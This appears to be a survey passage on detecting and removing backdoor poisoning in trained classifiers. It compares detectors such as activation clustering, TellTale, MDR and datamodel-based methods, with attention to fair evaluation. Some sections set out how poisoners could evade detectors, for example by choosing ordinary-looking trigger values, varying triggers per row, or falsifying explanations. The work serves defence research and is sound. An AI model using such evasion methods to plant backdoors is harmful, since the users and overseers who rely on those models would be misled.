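When the poisoning rate p is small, precision depends mainly on the false positive rate f. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, raising recall to 100% would improve precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 49%.

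Whether low precision matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged examples. Deleting 2,000 clean examples out of 100,000 may do little harm, but an analyst inspecting the flagged examples by hand would have to look at about 22 for each poisoned one. The defender also can't tell from the number of flags whether there has been an attack, because the detector flags 2,093 examples when 100 are poisoned and 2,000 when none are.

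Even at the best false positive rates reported recently, a detector can flag more clean images than poisoned ones. Gao and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.61% for the false positive rate of their detector, TellTale. They tested it against the clean-label attack Narcissus at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, which is 25 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. At the upper limit, TellTale would flag about 305 clean images alongside those 25.

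### Clean datasets and honest thresholds

Most defenders are in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table. As Gao and colleagues point out, most datasets in practice are clean, so a test should always include a run with no poison.

Activation clustering was one of the first detectors of backdoor poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, trained a network on the suspect data and recorded the values in its last hidden layer for each example. They then used k-means to split each class into two groups. When at least 10% of the target class was poisoned, the split separated poisoned examples from clean ones almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews.

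But k-means also splits a clean class in two, so something else has to decide whether either group is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three rules on poisoned and clean versions of the same classes:

- *Relative size*: a small group is suspicious. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, though the most uneven split was 70 to 30.
- *Silhouette score*: this measures how clearly the two groups separate. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 in poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 in clean ones, so no threshold sorts them all correctly.
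- *Reclassification*: remove one group, train a new model without it, and see how that model classifies the group. Divide the number of examples that get their own label by the number that get the most common other label. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

The third rule is the best of these, and its threshold of 1 leaves a wide margin for error. It works because the labels are false. A model trained without the poisoned stop signs labelled "speed limit" will classify them as stop signs. With clean-label poison, the new model's predictions would probably match the labels, so the rule would classify the poisoned group as clean.

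Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette score threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, which they chose after seeing the scores of poisoned and clean classes side by side. A defender with a new dataset has no poisoned copy to compare it with. In a fair test, the experimenter would set the threshold using one set of attacks and then measure performance on others.

Spectral signatures, the other well-known detector from 2018, requires even more from the defender. In its original form, the method looks for outliers among the network's internal representations of each class, not among the raw features. Gao and colleagues note that the defender needs the poisoning rate to decide how many examples to remove. Unlike an experimenter, a defender doesn't know that rate. If none of the data is poisoned, every example the method removes is clean.

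### What 183 papers tested

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They read 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and AI between 2018 and 2025, and recorded what each one tested and reported:

- About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both sets of very small images. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.
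- BadNets, from 2017, was one of the two most common attacks. The newest of the five most common dates from 2021, and papers largely overlooked clean-label attacks.
- Fewer than half the papers reported clean accuracy, compared with 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences that reported attack success.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.
- About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.
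- Fewer than 5% of the defences clean the data before training. Nearly 60% work on a model after training.

The low figure for clean accuracy is the most worrying, because a defence can always stop an attack by ruining the model.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They tested 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers) against five attacks, using four kinds of network and three image datasets: MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. None of the defences uses Shapley values. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some runs had no poisoned data.

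The table gives four examples from CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and networks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success, 1% poison | Clean accuracy, 20% poison | Attack success, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% | 46.5% | 95.3% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% | 60.5% | 20.7% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 23.1% |
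| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 9.1% | 68.3% |

AIBD, which repairs a trained model, leaves attack success very low at 1% poison, but its clean accuracy is below 4%, even when there is no attack. Spectral signatures keep more of the model's accuracy but leave most of the attacks working, though in the original experiments on CIFAR-10 they reduced attack success almost to the level of a clean model.

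Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poisoning rate rises. It did for spectral signatures, but PDB, which changes the training process, did better at 20% poisoning than at 1%. The decline may also be partly due to the attacks, which tend to work better with more poison.

How well a defence works can depend heavily on the dataset and the type of network. Metasift, which filters data before training, was close to useless on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, however, it was the only defence that worked well, with attack success of at most about 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. Another defence, Trap and Replace, reduced attack success on CIFAR-100 to about 7% with one network but only to about 51% with another.

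Test results also depend partly on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A single run may therefore be poor evidence of whether a defence works.

Abad and colleagues used the default settings for every defence in their experiments, which they admit probably understates what some can do. Spectral signatures, for instance, might have done better if given the right poisoning rate. The experiments also cover only images, so they don't show how defences for malware or network traffic would perform. Running the experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, which helps explain why most researchers test much less.

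### Other ways to clean malware data

Two methods that don't use Shapley values have been tested against the attack on malware classifiers that MDR was designed to stop. The first, nested training, trains an ensemble of models on different parts of the dataset and relies on poisoned files being unusually sensitive to noise in their features. On EMBER, *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* reports that nested training raised accuracy on malware with the trigger from 3.42% to 93.2%.

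That is a large improvement, but it may not have come from removing the poison. The same paper reports that an unpoisoned classifier could also have an accuracy of only 3.57% on this malware. If both figures concern the same trigger, the poison made hardly any difference, and a detector that removed all of it would have left accuracy at about 3.57%. In that case, nested training must have changed the classifier in some other way. That change is useful to a defender, but it makes 93.2% a poor measure of how well the method finds poison. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues add that nested training takes a lot of computation and lowers the model's ordinary performance.

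Their own method uses clustering and loss. A decision tree first selects the most important features, 16 of about 2,300 for EMBER. A clustering algorithm then groups the benign files by their values for those features. Files with the same trigger should fall into a few small groups.

To find those groups, the defender assumes the largest group is clean and trains a model on it and all the known malware. The defender then measures the model's loss on every other group, adds the 5% of groups with the lowest loss to the training data, and trains again. A model trained without poison should have a high loss on the poisoned files, so their groups should be among the last added. In the simplest version, the defender stops after adding 80% of the groups and discards the rest. In another version, the defender examines how much the loss on each group changes when that group is added to the training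 data.

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on a random tenth of EMBER. The table shows attack success against LightGBM with the second version. The defender either deletes the suspicious groups (*filtering*) or keeps them but replaces their most important features with values from files that appear clean (*patching*).

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Filtering | Patching |
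|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 19.5% |
| Independent | 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 36.1% |
| Independent | 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 47.2% |
| Combined | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| Combined | 1% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 36.0% |
| Combined | 2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 36.4% |

Filtering worked well against both attacks. With the independent attack at 4% poison, it cut the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 7.0%. Patching sometimes made attacks more successful, and it quadrupled the success rate of the combined attack at 1% poison. However, the classifier raised fewer false alarms after patching, calling about 1.7% of harmless files malicious, compared with about 2.1% after filtering. The figures are averages of only two runs, so small differences mean little.

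The method did even better on CTU-13, a dataset of network traffic, where the task was to recognise a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). At a poisoning rate of 1%, the simplest version of filtering reduced attack success from 88.5% to 0.15%. Filtering somewhat reduced the model's performance at other poisoning rates. At 0.1%, the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on clean test data was 86% after filtering and 91% after patching.

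MDR's figures look better, with more than 99.0% of the poison removed and a false positive rate below 0.1%. But those figures describe the files it removed, whereas Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues give the attack success and false alarms of the retrained classifier. The attacks also differed in strength. In the original eight-feature experiments on the full EMBER dataset, independent attacks with 1% poison succeeded 85–97% of the time, compared with 34% here. The two defences therefore can't be soundly ranked on this evidence.

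It is also hard to compare the detectors with defences designed for images. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues explain that many of these defences examine a neural network's internal representations, which a decision-tree ensemble doesn't have. Others look for one unusual class among many, but malware classifiers have only two. The researchers did adapt one method, Selective Amnesia, to a neural network for CTU-13. It trains the network on random labels until both the original task and the backdoor stop working, then retrains it for the task on trusted data. With trusted data equal to 5% of the training set, attack success fell from about 65% to 30%. That much trusted data would be expensive to obtain in security work.

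### How an example's loss changes during training

To use TellTale, the detector from Gao and colleagues, the defender records the network's loss on every training example after each pass through the data. The network learns a different task from poisoned examples than from clean ones, so the losses on the two kinds should follow different courses.

The difference isn't simply that poison has a higher or lower loss. Gao and colleagues found that images poisoned with an ordinary dirty-label trigger always had a lower loss than clean ones if the backdoor worked on inputs from any class. In a "partial" backdoor, which works only on inputs from one class, their loss was often higher. With Narcissus, it was always higher. They therefore look at the shape of the whole curve:

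1. Discard the early part of the curve, before training settles down.
2. Compress the rest with a neural network, to reduce noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the curve as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that can return one group if the data contain only one.

The last step is designed to avoid the main weakness of k-means, because it doesn't have to split a clean dataset in two. TellTale also needs no trusted data. Gao and colleagues used the same two DBSCAN settings throughout, which is fairer than tuning them for each attack.

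On CIFAR-10, TellTale found 97.2% to 99.9% of the poisoned images for four dirty-label triggers and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean images. The poisoning rate was 1% for three triggers and 5% for the fourth. Across all their experiments, which include audio, text and a task that predicts numbers instead of classes, Gao and colleagues report a recall of at least 95.52%.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* compares TellTale with two recent detectors, ASSET and CT. Its conference slides list comparisons on the Narcissus trigger, a partial backdoor and a dataset with no poison. CT failed against Narcissus. ASSET failed against the partial backdoor and flagged far too many images in the clean dataset. These tests are sensible, but they don't show that TellTale is better everywhere, because they concentrate on situations where the older methods were already known to be weak or had received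 little attention.

### Active paths in intrusion detection

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, describe a method closer to SHAP. It applies to networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. For any single input, such a network behaves like a linear formula, because some units are switched off and the others simply add up what they receive. The contribution of feature j to the output for example i is then

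φ(i, j) = β(i, j) × x(i, j)

where x is the feature's value and β is its slope in the formula. This is the Input×Gradient score that Nikulins and colleagues used on medical images. It takes far less computation than a Shapley value because it doesn't involve different groups of features.

The defender computes these scores for the training data and clusters them. The largest cluster should represent the model's normal behaviour. If another cluster differs from it mainly in one or two features, an analyst checks those features for repeated values.

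Høyheim and colleagues tested this on AIT-IDSv2, a dataset of about 1.9 million records of network traffic from simulated attacks. The trigger was a value for "time to live", a counter that limits how long a packet can travel. The largest recorded value is normally between 62 and 64, and the researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the data. They relabelled the malicious half of these records as benign.

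Of the 3,236 triggered records it clustered, the method put 3,233 into one group, which contained no other records. With a second trigger that also set the smallest time-to-live value to 61, it put 3,143 of 3,573 (88%) into the suspicious group. The detector missed more of the poison when the trigger had two features, which fits the earlier point that features in a trigger share the credit.

To repair the network without retraining it, Høyheim and colleagues removed those connections from the trigger features that the suspicious records used often and the other records did not. Accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose from 5.19% to 90.91% for the first trigger, and from 0% to 90.48% for the second. Accuracy on malicious traffic without the trigger was also about 91%, so the repair removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect.

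The test was fairly easy, however, because the poisoned examples had false labels and the trigger used a value that never occurred in the clean data. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, planted the backdoors themselves and have yet to compare their method with others. They also say that it can't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless correlation that the network relies on too heavily.

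### Where the methods have met the same data

Most of these methods have been tested on at least one of the same datasets as a Shapley-based detector, but a shared dataset is not enough for a direct comparison.

| Method | Test data | Closest test of a Shapley-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Handwritten digits, traffic signs, film reviews | MISA, on digits and traffic signs |
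| Spectral signatures | CIFAR-10 | Regression estimator, on CIFAR-10 |
| Nested training | EMBER | MDR, on EMBER |
| Clustering and loss | A tenth of EMBER, CTU-13 | MDR, on EMBER |
| TellTale | CIFAR-10 and others | Regression estimator, on CIFAR-10 |
| Active paths | AIT-IDSv2 | None on the same data |

The regression estimator and TellTale both search for poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but the estimator needs a triggered input that has already been caught, while TellTale needs only the training data. The estimator was also tested with 0.04% or 0.1% of the images poisoned, compared with 1% or more in most of TellTale's tests. Given these differences, the estimator's lower recall doesn't show that it is the worse method. MISA and activation clustering differ even more, since MISA checks inputs to a finished model and activation clustering checks training examples.

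In a direct comparison on the same poisoned networks, ShapPruning removed backdoors more reliably than Fine Pruning and Neural Cleanse. LAVA, which doesn't use Shapley values, reports better detection of bad data than earlier valuation methods. Neither result is evidence of how well MDR performs.

A useful experiment would also measure how much the Shapley values themselves contribute. Høyheim and colleagues' procedure would be convenient for this. An experimenter could replace its scores with SHAP values, keep the data, poison and clustering the same, and see whether the detector finds more of the poison. The experimenter could also do the reverse with MDR, replacing its SHAP values with a score that takes less computation. MDR also relies on repeated feature values and a test on known malware, and those steps might account for much of its success.

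## Can a poisoner who expects the detector avoid it?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks that were designed without considering the detector. An attacker who expects the detector can design the poison to evade it, which researchers call adaptive poisoning. Detectors rely on some difference between poisoned and clean examples, such as rare values or a repeated pattern. If the attacker can remove that difference and keep the backdoor working, the detector will miss the poison.

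### Hiding from a search for unusual files

Isolation Forest relies on poison being unusual. Severi and colleagues found that it missed their combined attack, whose trigger values already occur together in real benign files. To measure how much an attacker can gain this way, Utomo and colleagues kept the trigger's features fixed, chose its values in eight ways, and recorded how often each attack succeeded and how much of its poison Isolation Forest found.

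They used a fifth of the labelled training files in EMBER 2018 (120,000 files) and in the 64-bit part of EMBER 2024 (208,000). The classifier was LightGBM, the poisoning rate was 1%, and every label stayed correct. They also compared adding the trigger to random benign files with adding it to benign files that resemble malware, following a method that Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Not All Benignware Are Alike*.

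The table shows six of the eight ways of choosing values, with the trigger in malware-like files. The figures are averages over three runs, and poison recall is for Isolation Forest.

| Trigger values | EMBER 2018: attack success | EMBER 2018: poison recall | EMBER 2024: attack success | EMBER 2024: poison recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (MinPopulation) | 97.94% | 100% | 99.14% | 100% |
| Little influence of their own (CountAbsSHAP) | 98.87% | 99.71% | 99.04% | 100% |
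| Benign-looking and found together (CombinedSHAP) | 86.86% | 0.00% | 72.34% | 2.57% |
| Little influence and found together (CorrCountAbsSHAP) | 79.33% | 1.13% | 98.85% | 10.34% |
| 95th percentile of each feature (Quantile95) | 93.74% | 6.33% | 92.73% | 29.09% |
| Copied from typical benign files (BenignPrototype) | 42.66% | 0.00% | 67.19% | 0.00% |

CountAbsSHAP made the strongest backdoor on EMBER 2018, but Isolation Forest found nearly all of its poison. CombinedSHAP's attack success rate was 12 percentage points lower, but Isolation Forest found none of its poison. Quantile95's success rate was only 5 points lower than CountAbsSHAP's, and Isolation Forest missed 94% of its poison. Utomo and colleagues had set Isolation Forest to flag 2% of the data, so flagging files at random would have found about 2% of the poison. Isolation Forest found a smaller share than that in three of the six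 attacks on EMBER 2018.

Utomo and colleagues describe a trade-off between strength and stealth, but how much strength an attack gives up for stealth varies a lot. LowSignedSHAP, which isn't in the table, succeeded 88.74% of the time on EMBER 2018 with a poison recall of 98.63%. It was barely stronger than CombinedSHAP and far easier to detect. Utomo and colleagues consider CorrCountAbsSHAP and Quantile95 the best compromises, yet on EMBER 2018 CombinedSHAP was both stronger and harder to detect than CorrCountAbsSHAP. The difference in strength may be chance, because CorrCountAbsSHAP's success rate had a standard deviation of 19 points between runs.

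On EMBER 2024, the choice of files mattered even more than the choice of values. With the trigger in random benign files, none of the eight attacks succeeded more than 17.4% of the time. CountAbsSHAP's success rate fell from 99.04% to 15.42%, and CombinedSHAP's from 72.34% to 7.24%. On EMBER 2018, the same change reduced the rates to 69.68% and 46.87%. Isolation Forest still found all the CountAbsSHAP poison in both datasets, although the attack rarely worked on EMBER 2024.

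Utomo and colleagues changed the files' feature values but didn't build working programs, and they don't report how often the attacks succeeded after sanitisation and retraining. Their eight methods are general strategies, so an attacker who tuned the values against one particular detector might do better.

The experiments tested Isolation Forest, spectral signatures and HDBSCAN, none of which is based on SHAP. With malware-like files, spectral signatures found between 0.79% and 9.81% of the CorrCountAbsSHAP and Quantile95 poison, while HDBSCAN found between 26.5% and 43.7%. HDBSCAN searches for clusters, which is closer to what MDR does. In each of these attacks, all the poisoned files carry the same trigger values, however ordinary those values are. MDR searches for that repetition, so it might find poison that Isolation Forest misses.

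Malware-like files could help MDR. In the earlier example of a benign file, the content alone gave a 0.9 probability of "benign", and the trigger received a Shapley value of 0.24. Suppose instead that the content resembles malware and gives only 0.3 alone, but 0.95 with the trigger. The trigger then adds 0.65 after the content and 0.4 before it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.525. Choosing files that strengthen the attack would therefore also make the trigger stand out more in the SHAP values. Nobody appears to have tested this.

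### What kinds of poison could get past MDR?

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive test of MDR either. The conference slides by Wang and colleagues list a comparison with other defences and tests with different surrogate and deployed models, but no attack designed to evade MDR. The table below is therefore inferred from how MDR works, not from experiments.

| What MDR assumes | Poison that would violate it | Likely cost to the attacker |
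|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files share exact values | A trigger whose values vary between files | The classifier must still treat the different values alike |
| There is one trigger | Several triggers, each in part of the poison | The classifier has fewer examples from which to learn each one |
| The trigger's features vary across the dataset | A trigger in features that are nearly constant | Its values are rare, so a search for unusual files may find it |
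| The trigger is common in one community and rare elsewhere | A trigger that many ordinary files also carry | Clean files teach the classifier what those values normally mean |
| The surrogate learns the backdoor | Poison that affects only some kinds of model | The attacker needs to know both models |
| The known malware is genuine | Tampering with the malware half of the data | Correctly labelled malware with the trigger would weaken the backdoor |

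A detector that can be avoided is still useful if avoiding it makes the attack weaker or harder to carry out. For example, an attacker who poisons 1% of the training data and splits the poison equally among ten triggers has only 0.1% for each. In experiments by Severi and colleagues, even at 0.25%, eight-feature triggers succeeded only 50–69% of the time against LightGBM. The attacker could compensate by adding more poison, but would then have to get more files into the dataset.

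If ordinary files share the trigger, MDR deletes them along with the poison. BenignPrototype was the weakest attack in the table of results, which suggests that attackers can't rely much on shared triggers. But Utomo and colleagues don't say how many clean files matched each trigger, which a defender would need to know.

The surrogate is the easiest weakness to reduce. If the defender uses the same kind of model for the surrogate and for deployment, the poisoner has fewer ways to make poison that only one of them learns. Training several different kinds of surrogate would also help, but it would take more computing time and probably cause more false alarms.

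### Triggers that differ from row to row

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2026) comes closest to violating MDR's assumption of exact values. It attacks classifiers of tabular data, including census records, bank marketing records and credit card transactions. Most earlier attacks on such data write the same values into every poisoned row, but CatBack adds the same *change* to each one, so rows that start with different values can end up with different values. It first converts categories, such as a person's occupation, into numbers so that it can change them too. It gives every poisoned row the target label, which makes it a dirty-label attack.

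At a 2% poisoning rate, CatBack succeeded between 88% and 100% of the time in the main comparison, which covered five datasets and four kinds of model, including XGBoost, a decision-tree ensemble. The attacker designed the trigger on a different model, so they didn't need to know the victim's model. Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's AutoML service, which gave no warning and trained models on which the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

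CatBack was tested against spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, Beatrix, Fine Pruning and popular outlier detectors. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix never detected the attack. Fine Pruning failed in more than three-quarters of cases. So did spectral signatures, even though the defender knew the poisoning rate and the attacker used the most easily detected version of the trigger. Spectral signatures found most of the poison only on the bank marketing data, the smallest of the five datasets.

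None of these four defences uses Shapley values, so the results don't show how well MDR would work. MDR counts only exact matches when it compares values, which suggests that it would struggle. But the poisoned rows may still share some exact values. CatBack keeps every value within the feature's normal range, so changes that would go past the limit stop at the same value. It also favours changes that keep rows close to the most common values, and a feature with only a few categories can't vary much. A detector would then have to distinguish these partial matches from the many that occur by chance. The false labels might provide a second clue, which clean-label malware poison lacks.

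### Can the attacker falsify the explanations?

Attackers can manipulate explanations so that feature attributions misrepresent what drives a model's predictions. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on this and related problems, and sorts the attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both.

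The most worrying attack for backdoor detection is *full disguise*, in which the trigger changes the model's prediction but the explanation stays similar to the one a clean model would give for the clean input. Baniecki and Biecek say that backdoor attacks on explanations generally change both the data and the model. Other attackers fine-tune a trained model to change its explanations without changing its accuracy.

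An attacker who only contributes data can't fine-tune the defender's model. In MDR, the defender trains the surrogate and computes the SHAP values, so the attacker can influence detection only indirectly, through poisoned samples that affect what the surrogate learns or enter the background data. The effect through the background data is small at low poisoning rates.

An attacker is also limited by efficiency, the property that a file's Shapley values sum to the model's output minus a fixed baseline. In the earlier example, adding a trigger to a malicious file raised its probability of "benign" from 0.1 to 0.95. The file's Shapley values must therefore rise by 0.85 in total, even if the attacker can spread the increase over many features. Adding the trigger to a benign training file raised the probability only from 0.9 to 0.98, which leaves the attacker an increase of just 0.08 to hide. So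 efficiency is less useful to a defender who is cleaning training data than to one who examines inputs at test time.

A defender who downloads a finished model has much less protection, because the attacker may have controlled the whole training process. The server in SHERPA is in a similar position, because it computes the SHAP values itself but the participants train the models. A malicious participant who could guess the server's common inputs might train a model to produce normal-looking SHAP maps for them.

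Baniecki and Biecek give an example in which averaging several explanation methods resists manipulation better than using one. Averaging works there because the attacker targeted a single method. An attacker who expects averaging can try to manipulate the average instead.

### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

So far, each attack has succeeded by violating some assumption, which raises the question of whether a better detector could do without assumptions altogether. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that it couldn't. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

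1. A feature is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as "contains cat ears". "Contains the trigger" is a feature in the same sense.
2. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures.
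3. Some features work as triggers although nobody has tampered with the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish could make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball".
4. The same training set could therefore come from an attacker or from honest collection. A detector that sees only the data must give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers will be wrong.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector must assume something about the clean data or the attack. They contrast this with classical statistics, where methods for removing bad data can have guarantees. Those methods assume that the clean data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

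The hat and tennis ball examples don't prove that every trigger is hard to find. A yellow square in the same corner of 500 photographs is still suspicious, because people know that photographs don't normally have one. The fourth step also depends on the detector having only the data. If one supplier contributed all the cats with hats, records of where the pictures came from could reveal an attack that is undetectable from the pictures alone.

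Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences into four groups by their assumptions. The table adds two Shapley-based methods to the groups where they seem to fit.

| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different in the network's inner layers | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The attacker makes them look alike there |
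| The trigger has a certain form | Neural Cleanse, MDR | The trigger has another form, such as a natural-looking hat |
| Poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data | Inverse self-paced learning, Data Shapley with clean accuracy as the payoff | The poison is clean-label and still teaches the model something useful |
| Clean data has enough examples of every feature the model needs | Ensembles with a guaranteed resistance to poison | The model needs features that occur in only a few examples |

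### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that they tie to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, they consider models trained on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average score that these models give to the labels of examples with a certain feature when exactly k training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

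s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For a trigger, g(0) should be low, because a model trained without it won't give triggered images the attacker's label. If the training set has p poisoned examples and the backdoor works, g(p) must be high, so adding poisoned examples must make a large difference somewhere between 0 and p. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better backdoor, and that there would then be no basis for a detector to pick out the trigger instead.

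Their detector estimates strength with datamodels, the linear formulas that predict a model's output from the training examples it has seen. It works in four steps:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data.
2. For each training image, estimate how much every other training image raises or lowers the score for its label.
3. Search for a group of images that raise one another's scores much more than the other images do. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so start from a random group and swap images in and out as long as this helps. Do this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
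4. Score each image by how often it ends up in these groups, giving some groups more weight than others, and remove the images with the highest scores.

The regression estimator needed a triggered input that had already caused a mistake. This method instead uses each training image in turn as the test input. Two poisoned images should support each other's labels because both contain the trigger, so the defender can find them without having seen an attack.

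Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, four with false labels and four with clean labels. They deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the images (20% in one test) and retrained. Before the deletion, accuracy on images with the trigger was as low as 10.7%. After retraining, it was between 83.1% and 85.1% in all eight tests, close to the accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

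Inverse self-paced learning, which relies on the older assumption that poison doesn't help clean accuracy, gave higher accuracy on triggered images than the strongest-feature detector in six of the eight tests. But in the clean-label test with the most poison, where that assumption should fail, it reached only 71.3%, against 84.7% for the strongest-feature detector.

The assumption failed in one test with false labels and 5% poison. Khaddaj and colleagues trained each model on a random half of the data, which contained about 1,235 poisoned images. The backdoor already worked so well that adding another poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was zero. Even with knowledge of which images were poisoned, the strength scores separated them from clean ones with an AUC of only 60.9%. Training each model on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 99.3%.

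The experimenters could make that repair because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender wouldn't know whether the trigger was weak, saturated or absent. The argument about g(0) and g(p) shows only that a successful trigger is strong at some value of k, and the defender may measure it at a different value. In the idealised game described earlier, where any m poisons install the backdoor, the strength is zero except at the step from m − 1 to m. A Shapley value includes that step because it averages over groups of every size. A defender using datamodels could repeat the process with several subset sizes, but each of these experiments already required 100,000 models.

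### Backdoors that nobody planted

There are other cases like the tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for "natural backdoors" in 56 models from the internet that had been trained normally on clean data. The paper defines a natural backdoor as a single patch, word or other transformation that makes a model misclassify most inputs, even though a person would still recognise the original class.

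Tao and colleagues used 20 known kinds of planted backdoor as a guide to search for natural ones, which nobody planted. They found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused one ImageNet classifier to put 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images in a single class. Inserting the word "tomatoes" reversed a film-review classifier's result for 90% of the test reviews. Tools designed to find planted backdoors detected at most 65 of the 315.

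They trace these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. If tennis balls almost always appear in pictures labelled "tennis ball", training does little to make a model use anything else in the picture. The choice of model or training procedure can also affect these weaknesses.

Natural backdoors make a positive result ambiguous, since ShapPruning, for instance, might reconstruct a trigger from a model that nobody poisoned. Pruning the neurons responsible for it may still be sensible, because an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one.

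Sanitisation cannot remove a natural backdoor, because even a perfect detector would find no poisoned examples behind it. Natural backdoors may also explain why some triggered malware evaded an unpoisoned classifier in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*. Utomo and colleagues separate such evasion from the effect of poisoning by counting only triggered malware that the clean model detects. Retraining a model specifically to resist natural backdoors is more promising than cleaning its data. Tao and colleagues report that this removed the ones they studied while reducing accuracy by less than 2%.

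Poisoning can still be useful to an attacker even when models have natural backdoors. To find a natural backdoor, the attacker in Tao and colleagues' study needs access to the trained model and some sample inputs. A poisoner can choose the trigger before the model exists and may never see the model.

### When does a model have room for a backdoor?

Some classifiers can't be backdoored at all, at least in theory. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum studied two-class problems in which the attacker adds triggered examples with false labels and the learner picks a classifier that makes as few training errors as possible. They asked whether some available classifier could label ordinary data correctly and also give an arbitrary label to inputs that never occur naturally. They call the number of separate sets of such inputs that the classifier could memorise the *memorisation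 capacity*.

For example, a linear classifier for handwritten digits multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If a corner pixel is zero in every clean image, its weight can take any value without changing any clean prediction. An attacker can use this freedom by adding examples in which the corner is bright. The classifier would not have this freedom if the clean images contained every possible combination of pixels.

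Manoj and Blum proved that, in their setting, a backdoor attack is possible when the memorisation capacity for triggered inputs is at least one and impossible when it is zero. A capacity of k allows k different triggers at once, so a model with room for one backdoor may have room for several, which is a problem for a detector that expects only one. The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, and Souly and colleagues later found something similar in language models. But Manoj and Blum caution that their kind of analysis doesn't automatically extend to deep networks, and that it can't explain why those networks succeed on new data.

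They also compared two defenses: removing enough poison before training, and training a classifier that resists every possible trigger. With enough clean data and a limited share of poison, a method for either one can be converted into a method for the other. A defender therefore can't avoid the difficulty of finding the poison by choosing a more robust training method.

This equivalence assumes that the defender knows every change an attacker might use as a trigger, though not which one the attacker chose. That is a lot to assume for photographs, where almost anything could be a trigger. It's more realistic for malware, because many changes would stop a program from working. A defender could focus on a list like the 17 features that Severi and colleagues could alter in real files, but only as long as attackers don't find ways to alter others.
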